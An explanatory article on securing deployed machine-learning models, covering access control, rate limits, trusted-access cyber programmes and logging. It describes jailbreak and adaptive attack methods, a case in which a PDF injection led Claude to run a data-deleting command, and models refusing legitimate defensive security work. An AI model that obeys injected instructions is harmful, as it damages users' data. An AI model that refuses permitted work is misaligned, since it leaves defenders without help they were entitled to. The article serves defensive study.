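# Operational security for deployed machine-learning models: access restriction, telemetry and runtime defences

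## What does it mean to secure a model that is already in use?

Operational security for machine-learning models means protecting a trained model once outsiders can send it queries. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that training has fitted to data. Classifiers assign an input to a category, such as spam or not spam. Large language models produce text, and companies increasingly connect them to tools such as e-mail, databases and web browsers. Either kind usually runs inside an inference service, the system that takes a query, passes it to the model and returns the answer. The provider is the company that runs this service. A deployer builds a product that uses the service through an API, an interface for other programs.

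Once a model is in use, the attacker is usually a customer, or looks like one. They have an account and send roughly the kind of queries the service exists to answer. Defending against them is therefore different from preventing theft of the weight files or protecting the training data.

### The path of one query

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday. A language-model service with tools handles the message roughly in the stages below, though details vary between services and a simple classifier may lack several of the stages.

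The service first checks the account. The airline's software sends a key, a long secret string that identifies the caller and determines what it may use. An attacker can steal the key, open many accounts under false names, or look for an entry point where the check was never turned on.

An input filter then examines the message, using either fixed rules or a second model trained to spot forbidden requests. The filter can miss a forbidden request because the same meaning can be expressed in many forms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, cites a chatbot that blocked a forbidden term in plain English but gave the harmful information when the term was written as a picture built from keyboard characters.

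Next, the model receives the traveller's message, the airline's standing instructions and perhaps some pages that the service has retrieved, all as one run of text. At this stage, attackers try to make the model misjudge its input or break its rules. They can also use its answers to copy the model or recover its training data.

To move the flight, the model must call a tool, the booking system, and the tool's reply goes back to the model as more text. Anyone who can write something that a tool will later fetch, such as a hotel review or an e-mail, can therefore add text to the model's input. The potential harm depends on the tool's permissions. A tool that issues refunds is more dangerous than one that only looks up bookings.

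An output filter inspects the model's answer before the user sees it, but an attacker may get the model to disguise the answer so that it passes. A service can also reveal too much without any filter failing, for instance by returning a numerical confidence score that the user does not need.

The last stage is the log, or telemetry, which records how a service is used: queries, answers, accounts, timing, tool calls and errors. Attackers try to stay below the threshold that triggers an alert. The log is also worth stealing because it contains private conversations, and an intruder who can edit it can remove the traces of an attack. To prevent such tampering, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends backup storage in which nobody can alter an entry.

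### What attackers want, and what they need for it

Most attacks on a running service require only black-box access, which means the attacker can send queries and see answers but cannot see the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The number of queries an attacker needs varies enormously with the aim, and a limit on queries can only stop attacks that need many of them.

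Evasion means altering an input so that a model gives the wrong output. Researchers have defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. With black-box access, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop the altered input against it, and then use that input on the real target, which may receive only the finished attack. Fraudsters often use methods that require no such calculations. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

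Model extraction is the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour through queries. For example, a rival might send a great many sentences to a translation service and train its own model on the replies. The attacker needs only black-box access. A more capable copy takes more queries, from a modest number for a small classifier to a very large number for a language model. Recognising extraction attempts in ordinary traffic is a separate problem.

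Some attackers want to extract private data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, proof that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. An attacker can test for this by querying the model about that record and checking whether it is unusually confident, which may take only a few queries if the service returns scores. Recovering unknown records is harder. In the oldest version of this problem, the attacker reconstructs a database from answers to statistical questions. The first published attack needed exponentially many queries, but later researchers reduced this to a polynomial number.

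A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it is meant to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making something dangerous might ask again and say the request is research for a novel. The user needs only an ordinary account. Once a working prompt circulates, one query is enough, but finding a new one can take many. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known automated method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). It adds that skilled people routinely outperform such methods by trial and error.

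In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The victim is the user or the deployer. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer planted such instructions in a PDF file. When a user asked Claude, a language model that had control of a computer, to work with the file, the model ran a command to delete the user's data. *ATLAS* (2020), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes the case. An attacker can carry out this kind of attack without having an account with the service or sending it any queries, although they may first need to test wordings on an account of their own.

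Finally, running a large model costs money, and some attackers just want the computing time. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant since renamed OpenClaw, exposed on the public internet, some without any login. Their configuration files held credentials, including keys for Anthropic's API. Anyone who copies such a key can run queries at the owner's expense, presumably as many as possible before the owner notices. In a related attack, someone with black-box access sends inputs that require unusually large amounts of computation, so that other customers have to wait.

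### Why ordinary software security is necessary but not enough

The ClawdBot case was a configuration failure that ordinary measures would have prevented, as they would much else that goes wrong with deployed models. Most of what the NSA and its partners recommend is standard practice for any server, including encryption, strong login procedures, firewalls and prompt updates. More specialised defences do little for a provider that neglects these measures.

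The first difficulty is that a model's input is hard to validate. A web form can reject anything in a date field that is not a date, because a programmer can specify in advance what counts as valid. A language model accepts any text, and an image classifier accepts any image of the right size. A photograph of the road sign with stickers on it is a valid image, and no specification exists that a program could use to reject it. In a language model, the instructions and the material to work on also arrive in the same stream of text.

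The defender also cannot rely on proof. In cryptography, security properties cover every attacker within a stated limit of computing power. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so engineers adopt most protections because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack technique may undo them.

A single query can also be harmless on its own. A rival trying to copy a translation service, for example, sends it sentences to translate, as any customer would. The evidence of an attack is in the series of queries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes in *Machine learning principles* that many attacks involve querying a model repeatedly, often much faster than a typical user would. However, a patient attacker can slow down, and one with fifty accounts can spread the queries so thinly that no single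 account looks unusual.

The attacker also learns from every answer. If a classifier returns a confidence score, an attacker trying to evade it can change a few pixels, keep the change if the score for the correct label falls, and repeat. If the service returns only the label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already misjudges and move it in small steps towards an innocent-looking one, backing off whenever the label changes. Withholding the score therefore slows the attack but does not stop it. The NCSC recommends limiting output but acknowledges this.

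An attacker can also learn from a language model's refusals. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 test scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds, reading each response before choosing its next approach. When they counted only the first attempt, the attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time. A provider who tested only first attempts would have learned almost nothing about an attacker who reads the refusal and tries again.

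### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Machine-learning researchers, however, have repeatedly tested defences against weaker attacks, only for others to break those defences later. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

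The same thing has now happened with language models. A common way to test a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection is to run it on a fixed collection of known attack prompts. Those prompts date from earlier models, and the defence's designers may have seen them, or similar ones, while building it. A good score then shows that the defence stops those prompts, but it is little evidence that the defence would stop a new one.

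Nasr and colleagues tested this on 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against most of them, the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep a model on its user's task when it reads untrusted text. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. On a standard set of simulated tasks for tool-using models, the stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then ran a search in which a language model proposed variations on an attack and the program kept the best-scoring ones each round. This raised the success rate above 95% against both defences. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, people found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third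 defence, RPO, is a protective prompt that its designers optimised against earlier jailbreaks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work, gave it ample computing power, and tested the defence on its own. They wanted to know whether a defence can be relied on at all, and deliberately left aside how much effort it takes to break one. A live service can combine several defences, count failed attempts and suspend the account that makes them, so the 95% figure does not predict an attacker's success rate against such a service. It does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence works. Anyone who claims that a stack of weak defences is strong should have to demonstrate it against attackers who know the whole stack.

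### Four layers, and how official guidance divides the work

If no single barrier is dependable, it is practical to use several that fail in different ways. These barriers form four layers. Access restriction determines who may query the model, how often, and how detailed its answers are. Recording and detection reveal patterns across a series of queries that a single query would not show. Hardening covers every measure that acts on a single exchange, including filters, more robust models, and limits on what a tool may do with instructions from untrusted text. Response covers actions taken after an attack is discovered, from closing an account to withdrawing a model. The layers depend on each other. An operator can ban an abusive user only after someone notices the abuse, and a query limit does little if users can open new accounts for free.

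Government bodies and research organisations have published several sets of guidance on securing deployed models, organised in different ways. The NCSC follows the life of a system from design to decommissioning. It places output limits and logging under deployment, and input cleaning and incident handling under operation. The NSA and its partners write for organisations that run a model somebody else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud, and not for those that only use a service others have deployed. MITRE starts from attack techniques and lists mitigations. NIST's taxonomy mainly classifies attacks, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it also discusses which protections exist against each class and where they fall short.

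RAND, a US research organisation, groups security controls by phase. The deployment controls in its *Securing the AI Lifecycle* all concern protecting model weights. Its *Baseline Security Controls* lists the controls for a model in use, eight for customer-facing products and ten for internal ones.

| | Restrict access | Record and detect | Harden inputs and answers | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
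| NCSC | Output detail according to the user's role | Logs, with criteria for suspicious use | Input cleaning; detection of unusual inputs | Vulnerability reports from outsiders; incident reporting |
| NSA | Authentication and authorisation for the API | Logs of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors; alerts | Validation of all input; minimal output | Blocking of suspect users; disconnection; return to an earlier version |
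| MITRE | Identity checks; limits per user, key or device | Monitoring of queries; logs of filter decisions | Checks on prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and answers | Updates to filters and tests after observed failures |
| RAND | Separate keys per application, with minimum privileges | Monitoring for misuse | Strict input validation | Reporting paths; rewards for reported jailbreaks |

The lists agree in broad outline but differ in what they leave out. RAND names no query limit in either of its lists for models in use, while MITRE has a separate entry for such limits that covers short-term caps and longer-term quotas. RAND also puts automated anomaly detection only on the internal list, which seems odd because the public product is the one strangers can reach. *Input threats*, from the security non-profit OWASP, includes a named control for unwanted series of inputs, which comes closest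 to addressing queries that look harmless one at a time.

The lists also differ in age. MITRE issued an edition in July 2026 and revised many of its mitigations at the end of that month, including those on query limits and filters for language models. The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy appears to be from March 2025. The OECD's catalogue entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), updated in May 2026, describes that edition. The NCSC refers readers to NIST's 2023 edition, and the guide from the NSA and its partners dates from April 2024.

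All of this is advice. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and the NCSC warns readers against treating its principles as a checklist or as a framework for grading a system. RAND gives a reason for each control, typically that it "helps reduce the likelihood" of some harm, but gives no figure for the reduction. MITRE comes nearest to evidence, because its case studies separate real incidents from researchers' exercises. Those cases show that an attack is possible or has happened, but not that the recommended control would have stopped it. MITRE acknowledges that query limits may do nothing against an attack that needs only a few requests, or one that the attacker prepares on a local copy of the model.

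## Who may query the model, and how is access restricted?

A service restricts access by establishing who is calling (authentication) and deciding what that caller may do (authorisation). People usually log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Programs send an API key, which works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot tell an airline's booking software from a thief who has copied its key. Several ordinary controls are therefore meant to make a copied key less useful.

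### Keys, privileges and networks

If ten applications share one key, a thief who copies it gets the access of all ten, and replacing it interrupts all ten. Giving each application its own key, as RAND advises, avoids both problems. A narrowly scoped key might allow only calls to one small model from one project, up to a fixed monthly spending limit. These restrictions follow the rule of least privilege, which gives every person or program only the access its task requires.

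An expiry date limits how long a stolen key can be used. A key that lasts a week is useless to someone who finds it in an old code archive a month later. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for customers who do sensitive security work, the lowest tier may use only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it may not use API keys at all. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead, in which the customer's software holds no permanent secret. The cloud platform that runs the software confirms its identity in a signed statement, which the model service exchanges for a short-lived access token. A thief can still steal the token but has to use it before it expires.

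A company that runs a model for its own staff can also put it on a separate part of its network that can be reached only through a gateway server. RAND recommends firewalls, gateways and this kind of segmentation for both public and internal products. For internal systems, it also recommends restricting which network resources and internal services the language model can reach.

A public service can restrict sensitive requests to approved networks, even though it cannot hide its own address. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. If an approved customer's request fails, OpenAI tells the customer to check that their network address is on the allowlist. With an allowlist, a stolen key fails on the thief's own machine, although it may still work from inside the victim's network.

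### What a rate limit stops and what it delays

Many services limit the rate of queries with a token bucket, in which each token is a permit to send one request, not a word fragment. The bucket holds at most b tokens, and the service adds r tokens a minute until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token, and the service rejects requests when the bucket is empty. Over t minutes, a caller can use at most b tokens from the start and rt tokens added since, so the service accepts at most b + rt requests.

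With b = 100 and r = 60 a minute, an account can send 160 requests in the first minute and 100 + 60 × 1,440 = 86,500 in a day. This limit is tight for somebody trying to flood the service but loose for most other attackers. Evasion methods that need 1,000 queries would finish in 15 minutes, and the 256,000-query automated jailbreak search that Nasr and colleagues describe would take just under three days. An attacker with k accounts can send k(b + rt) requests in t minutes, so with 50 accounts that search would take about 84 minutes.

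A provider could set the rate limit r to one request a minute, which would stretch the search on a single account to nearly six months but make the service useless to an airline with thousands of passengers. The limit has to accommodate the busiest legitimate customer, so it makes sense to give new accounts a low limit and raise it for customers with an established record. A quota, which caps total requests over a longer period, works better against a patient attacker. At 10,000 requests a month, the same search would take more than two years.

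Requests to a language model vary greatly in how much computation they need, since one may require a single word and another an analysis of a whole book. Providers therefore tend to limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests. They often also let customers cap their spending, which limits the charges if a customer's key is stolen.

Rate limits and quotas can stop a flood of requests or a program stuck in a loop, and can cap the bill. They only delay model copying and the search for a new jailbreak, and the delay helps little unless somebody examines the traffic in the meantime.

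### Stolen keys and open servers

Someone who steals a working key bypasses every check the service made on the key's owner. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who stole cloud credentials through a flaw in a web framework and used them to run language models at the victim's expense, a practice it called LLMjacking. The intruders had software that tested credentials against ten AI services, and they seemed to be preparing to sell access through a proxy so that buyers would never see the credentials. Sysdig estimated that an intruder running the models at full use could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, and later that year it estimated more than $100,000 a day for more expensive models.

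Microsoft sued one such business in December 2024 and widened the lawsuit in February 2025. It accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' exposed credentials from public sources, using them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's own, and reselling the access. According to Microsoft, the group altered the services' capabilities and gave buyers instructions for producing harmful material, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Customers whose credentials are used this way lose money, and the service's records also attribute the abuse to them.

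Criminals have since automated the search for keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on cases the company had disrupted, describes a French-speaking operator suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. The operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million different Android apps, take them apart and scan the code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A program checked these and posted the working ones to a chat group as they came in.

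Operators in the same cluster also stole AI keys from their targets' software suppliers during several intrusions. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. A key that expired after seven days would have ended this use sooner, unless the attacker could still get into the place where it was stored and take its replacement. A spending cap might not have stopped the attacker, because reconnaissance and coding need not cost more than a busy company's normal use.

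Some deployed models can be queried without any credentials. Ollama, a popular free program for running downloaded models on one's own hardware, requires no password. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, but an operator can open it to everyone by changing one network setting. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 distinct Ollama hosts on the public internet, in 130 countries. Nearly half advertised the ability to call tools, so an intruder may be able to do more than use up computing time. The scans ran for 293 days, so fewer hosts were presumably reachable on any one day, and some may have been decoys. A 2025 search by Cisco found about 1,100 hosts, but it used different methods, so the two totals do not measure growth.

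### Identity and location

An account does not establish who the user is, and opening a new one may require only an e-mail address. Identity verification makes new accounts harder to open. Anthropic's security programme may ask individuals for a government photo document and a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. For other customers, the checks depend on the use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* argues that such checks are justified for high-risk uses of AI but not for summarising a sports team's tactics, and warns that users may leave for other services.

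Hardware keys address a different weakness, the theft of a verified person's login. A hardware key is a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge from the genuine website, so a false login page cannot collect anything reusable. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that individual members of its security programme would need one from 1 September, though a later help page gives existing members until 1 October. Yubico, which makes such keys, welcomed the rule in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* and reported that OpenAI was also tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

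Regional blocks usually rely on a caller's network address, payment card or telephone number. A virtual private network can hide the caller's real address, and a subsidiary in a permitted country can get past all three checks. To address the use of subsidiaries, Anthropic extended its restrictions in September 2025 to companies more than half owned by entities from unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. Enforcing this rule requires investigating ownership, and a reseller in a permitted country can still pass queries on. Those who want to copy a model at scale use networks of fraudulent accounts and proxies.

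In June 2026 the US government became involved in restricting model access by location and nationality. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says that Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after an export-control order of 12 June. The administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use them. Under US export rules, giving technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. This may explain why Anthropic shut everyone out, since a narrower restriction would have required it to know each user's nationality. Two weeks later Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to selected organisations, as *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*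 (Moon, 2026) also reports. According to LB.ua, there were more than 100 of these organisations, all American. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose details it had given to the authorities.

### Trusted access for security work

Providers have gone further in cybersecurity than in any other field in tying a model's capabilities to the user's identity. A security tester needs a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to find out whether the flaw is dangerous. An attacker needs the same program to break in, and the two may send the model identical requests. Providers therefore block many such requests from ordinary users and relax the blocks for people they have vetted.

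OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, and added a specialised model in the programme's next phase. Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos, which it offered in April only to organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing critical software. It relaxed the filters on its less capable models through a separate verification programme. According to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026), OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May, shortly after Glasswing. It divided the initiative into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

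On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification programme into one three-tier scheme, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Both companies' programmes now look similar in their published descriptions.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue: individuals and organisations | Defense Access: individuals and organisations |
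| Authorised attacks and exploit development | Red: organisations only | Red Team Access: organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Most sensitive access | GPT-6 Cyber: separate approval within Red | Specialized Access: up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |
| Checks on individuals | Identity check, paid plan, hardware key | Photo document, possibly a live selfie, paid plan |
| Records | No automatic exemption from data retention | Retention required, with some exemptions |
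| Work for outside customers | Through a separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

The upper tiers require far more evidence than the lower ones. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access must prove that its organisation runs a security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It must also show professional certificates, published work or an edited test report, and attest to background checks and control over its outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access is for tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. A company does not qualify just by operating a power grid, because most of its security staff defend the grid and do not need to attack it.

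The tiers differ sharply in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, including login bypasses and exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

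Anthropic's tiers show a similar jump. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Both companies chose offensive tasks, so the low figures for the defensive tiers partly reflect intended policy. The figures do not measure how often the safeguards block ordinary defensive work.

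After approval, access must still be enabled. With OpenAI, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in its coding application a user then turns on a toggle for the request. With earlier models, an API request that named no tier received the highest one available to the caller. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the request specifies a higher tier. This applies least privilege to each request, so forgetting the setting does not grant extra access. With Anthropic, administrators assign access to a workspace or role, and the company advises them to give each tier only to people who need it.

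Customers who want fewer blocks must accept monitoring. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models. For now it excludes most customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. Anthropic's programme also forbids some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI decides on data retention separately from approval. For GPT-6 Cyber it added more frequent checks during high-risk requests, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reports in CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

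Since September, Anthropic has let independent researchers apply for Defense Access to Mythos, which it reserved for chosen organisations in April, though filters still block most offensive work. OpenAI, meanwhile, has tied its newer general models more closely to its upper tier, Red. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that a small group of testers would be the first to use GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work, and that access through Blue would follow. In late November, Blue members still had standard safeguards on that model unless their organisation also had Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red reduces refusals. A Blue member may therefore find an older model more useful for security work than a newer one.

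### The case for graded access

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that a developer can let people use a model through a service that restricts dangerous uses and allows safe ones, instead of either publishing the model or withholding it. For this to work, users must be unable to remove the restrictions by modifying or reconstructing the model, so he favoured cloud services over software that runs on the user's own machine. The provider can also tighten a rule or withdraw a capability later if it learns of a new danger.

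Later work on differential access added a preference for defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes ways to get cyber capabilities to defenders while restricting attackers. These range from promoting low-risk tools to denying access to the most dangerous ones by default. The hope is that defenders will find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable tools.

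Identity helps because it supplies information that the request lacks. Suppose that 950 defenders and 50 criminals ask for a working exploit. A filter that sees only the text must serve all of them or refuse all of them. A verification process that admits 80% of the defenders and 2% of the criminals would let in 760 defenders and one criminal. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, but they illustrate two weaknesses. The process would turn away 190 defenders, and the one criminal it admitted could sell access to the other 49.

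There is evidence that defenders use the access they are given. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and the company prepared patches for 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, at a cost of $1.2 million. These are the companies' own counts, and they don't measure how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Anthropic's September report provides more direct evidence on prevention, as the company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable in the cases it investigated. That is encouraging, but Mythos had few users, its safeguards were unusually strict, and Anthropic can report only the abuse it detected.

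### Objections and replies

Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on legitimate researchers. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options of Git, a standard tool for managing code, and receiving a notice that the request appeared to break the rules. A bank can meet the requirements for the upper tiers more easily than a two-person firm can, and individuals cannot apply for them, however skilled they are. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

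Anthropic and OpenAI have partly addressed concerns about restricted access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and it accepts alternative evidence from small testing firms, such as a year-old business registration plus two certified testers and a recent client reference. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. This funding addresses the fear that only rich companies will benefit, but it does not help people whom the rules exclude.

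Open-source software is a harder case because volunteers maintain code that rich companies depend on. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restriction gives selected defenders a head start but argues that it leaves independent maintainers to deal with the results of automated discovery tools. Anthropic admits maintainers to Defense Access, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company was spending substantial computing power on free repairs to open-source code. However, a maintainer who receives hundreds of valid reports still has to review them, and access to a better model solves only part of that problem.

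Wrongly flagging legitimate requests does the most damage in an emergency. In July 2026, after OpenAI's own test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, the responders tried to use Anthropic's models to investigate, but the models refused. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the responders turned to an openly available Chinese model instead. The refusals seem to have seriously hindered the defence without hindering the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thinks that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It helps only those who apply in advance, since even a two-day review is too long during a break-in.

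Anthropic warns approved members that its filters may still block permitted work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. Its researcher Fouad Matin defended the safeguards in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, saying that without them the same capabilities could make attackers more effective. That risk justifies some restriction, but how much depends on the safeguards' error rates for ordinary defensive work, which the companies' results on offensive tasks do not show.

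The provider also gets to decide who can defend themselves well. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, a criterion that leaves much to its judgement. It declined to name the organisations that would test Astra first. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant's remedy is to reapply to Anthropic after seven days. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier, which might reasonably worry a foreign power company after the events of June.

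Defenders of the system can reply that someone has to decide who gets access unless everyone does, and that published criteria are better than April's hand-picked list. Anthropic's criteria are fairly concrete and include the names of acceptable certificates. An independent appeals process would still help, particularly for a firm whose business comes to depend on approval.

A criminal may also pay an approved tester for the use of a verified account. Neither a passport check nor a hardware key prevents this, because the passport is genuine and the tester can hand over the key or pass on the buyer's questions. A good record does not guarantee honest intentions either. Reporting flaws can help an individual qualify for Defense Access, but one of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies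 that he or she had also broken into.

Providers use contract terms, technical limits and monitoring to control how access is shared. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit members from passing access to outsiders without approval. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers, and an organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. When a security firm works for clients, its staff must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet accept products in which customers can write prompts, because unverified people would then be using a verified account. OpenAI's partner programme allows more. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that approved partners can build OpenAI's models into security products and managed services. OpenAI then has to trust the partner to do some of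 the screening.

### When the weights are public

Every control described so far depends on a service that can refuse a request. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware, with no account, rate limit or outside record, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot withdraw the copy. They can attach a licence that forbids harmful use, but they can enforce it only through the courts and only against people who can be identified. Shevlane's condition that users must be unable to modify the system fails as soon as the weights are released.

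Public weights also limit what restrictions on other models can achieve. If an openly available model can write a given exploit, blocking the same request elsewhere mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules. Restricting a capability is more useful while open models lack it. O'Shei is right that restriction gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they repair before equivalent models become widely available.

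A company that deploys an open model on its own server can still use most of the ordinary controls, because the server can reject requests. The company can require a login at a gateway, issue separate expiring keys, set quotas, keep the server off the public internet and restrict the model's access to tools and internal systems. It can also put filters in front of the model and log its use. The operators of exposed Ollama servers could have done much of this with standard software. These measures protect the company's computing power, data and users, but they do not prevent an attacker from downloading the same model and using it elsewhere.

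## What should be recorded, and who may read it?

Even with identity checks and rate limits, a provider has many customers it cannot fully trust, and it has to keep records to learn what they do with the model. Those records also contain medical questions, legal drafts and unreleased source code, so the choice of what to log determines which customers' confidential information the provider stores.

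### What a useful log contains

Suppose the airline's assistant pays out a refund that nobody requested. A log of only the traveller's message and the final answer would show an investigator a conversation about moving a flight. Logging the tool calls as well would reveal the refund order and, just before it, a hotel review containing hidden instructions. Recording the model's version number lets the investigator test whether the same review still triggers a refund on the current model.

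MITRE ATLAS accordingly recommends logging inputs and outputs for every deployed model, and more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Agent logs should also include intermediate steps and decisions, data access, tool use, commands that install software, and the agent's identity. MITRE suggests that logging may deter attackers who want to stay unnoticed, which is plausible, though it cites no evidence.

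| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | A jailbreak, a prompt injection, or private data in an answer |
| Model version | Whether an attack that worked last month still works |
| Account and end-user identifier | One person behind many requests, or one abuser among a deployer's customers |
| Network address and payment details | Several accounts under the same control, or a key in use from an unfamiliar place |
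| Token counts and timing | Floods of requests, unusually expensive inputs, a stolen key that runs day and night |
| Filter scores and refusals | Somebody rewording a refused request until it passes |
| Tool calls, arguments and results | Instructions hidden in fetched text, or a tool used to steal or delete data |

PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS, lists 17 techniques and sub-techniques that logging can help expose. Its specific advice for tool calls is to log each one and look for malicious calls. For model extraction and attempts to determine whether a record was in the training data, its only guidance is the general remark that logs can help identify stolen data. Recognising the queries used in these two attacks requires statistical tests on the traffic as a whole.

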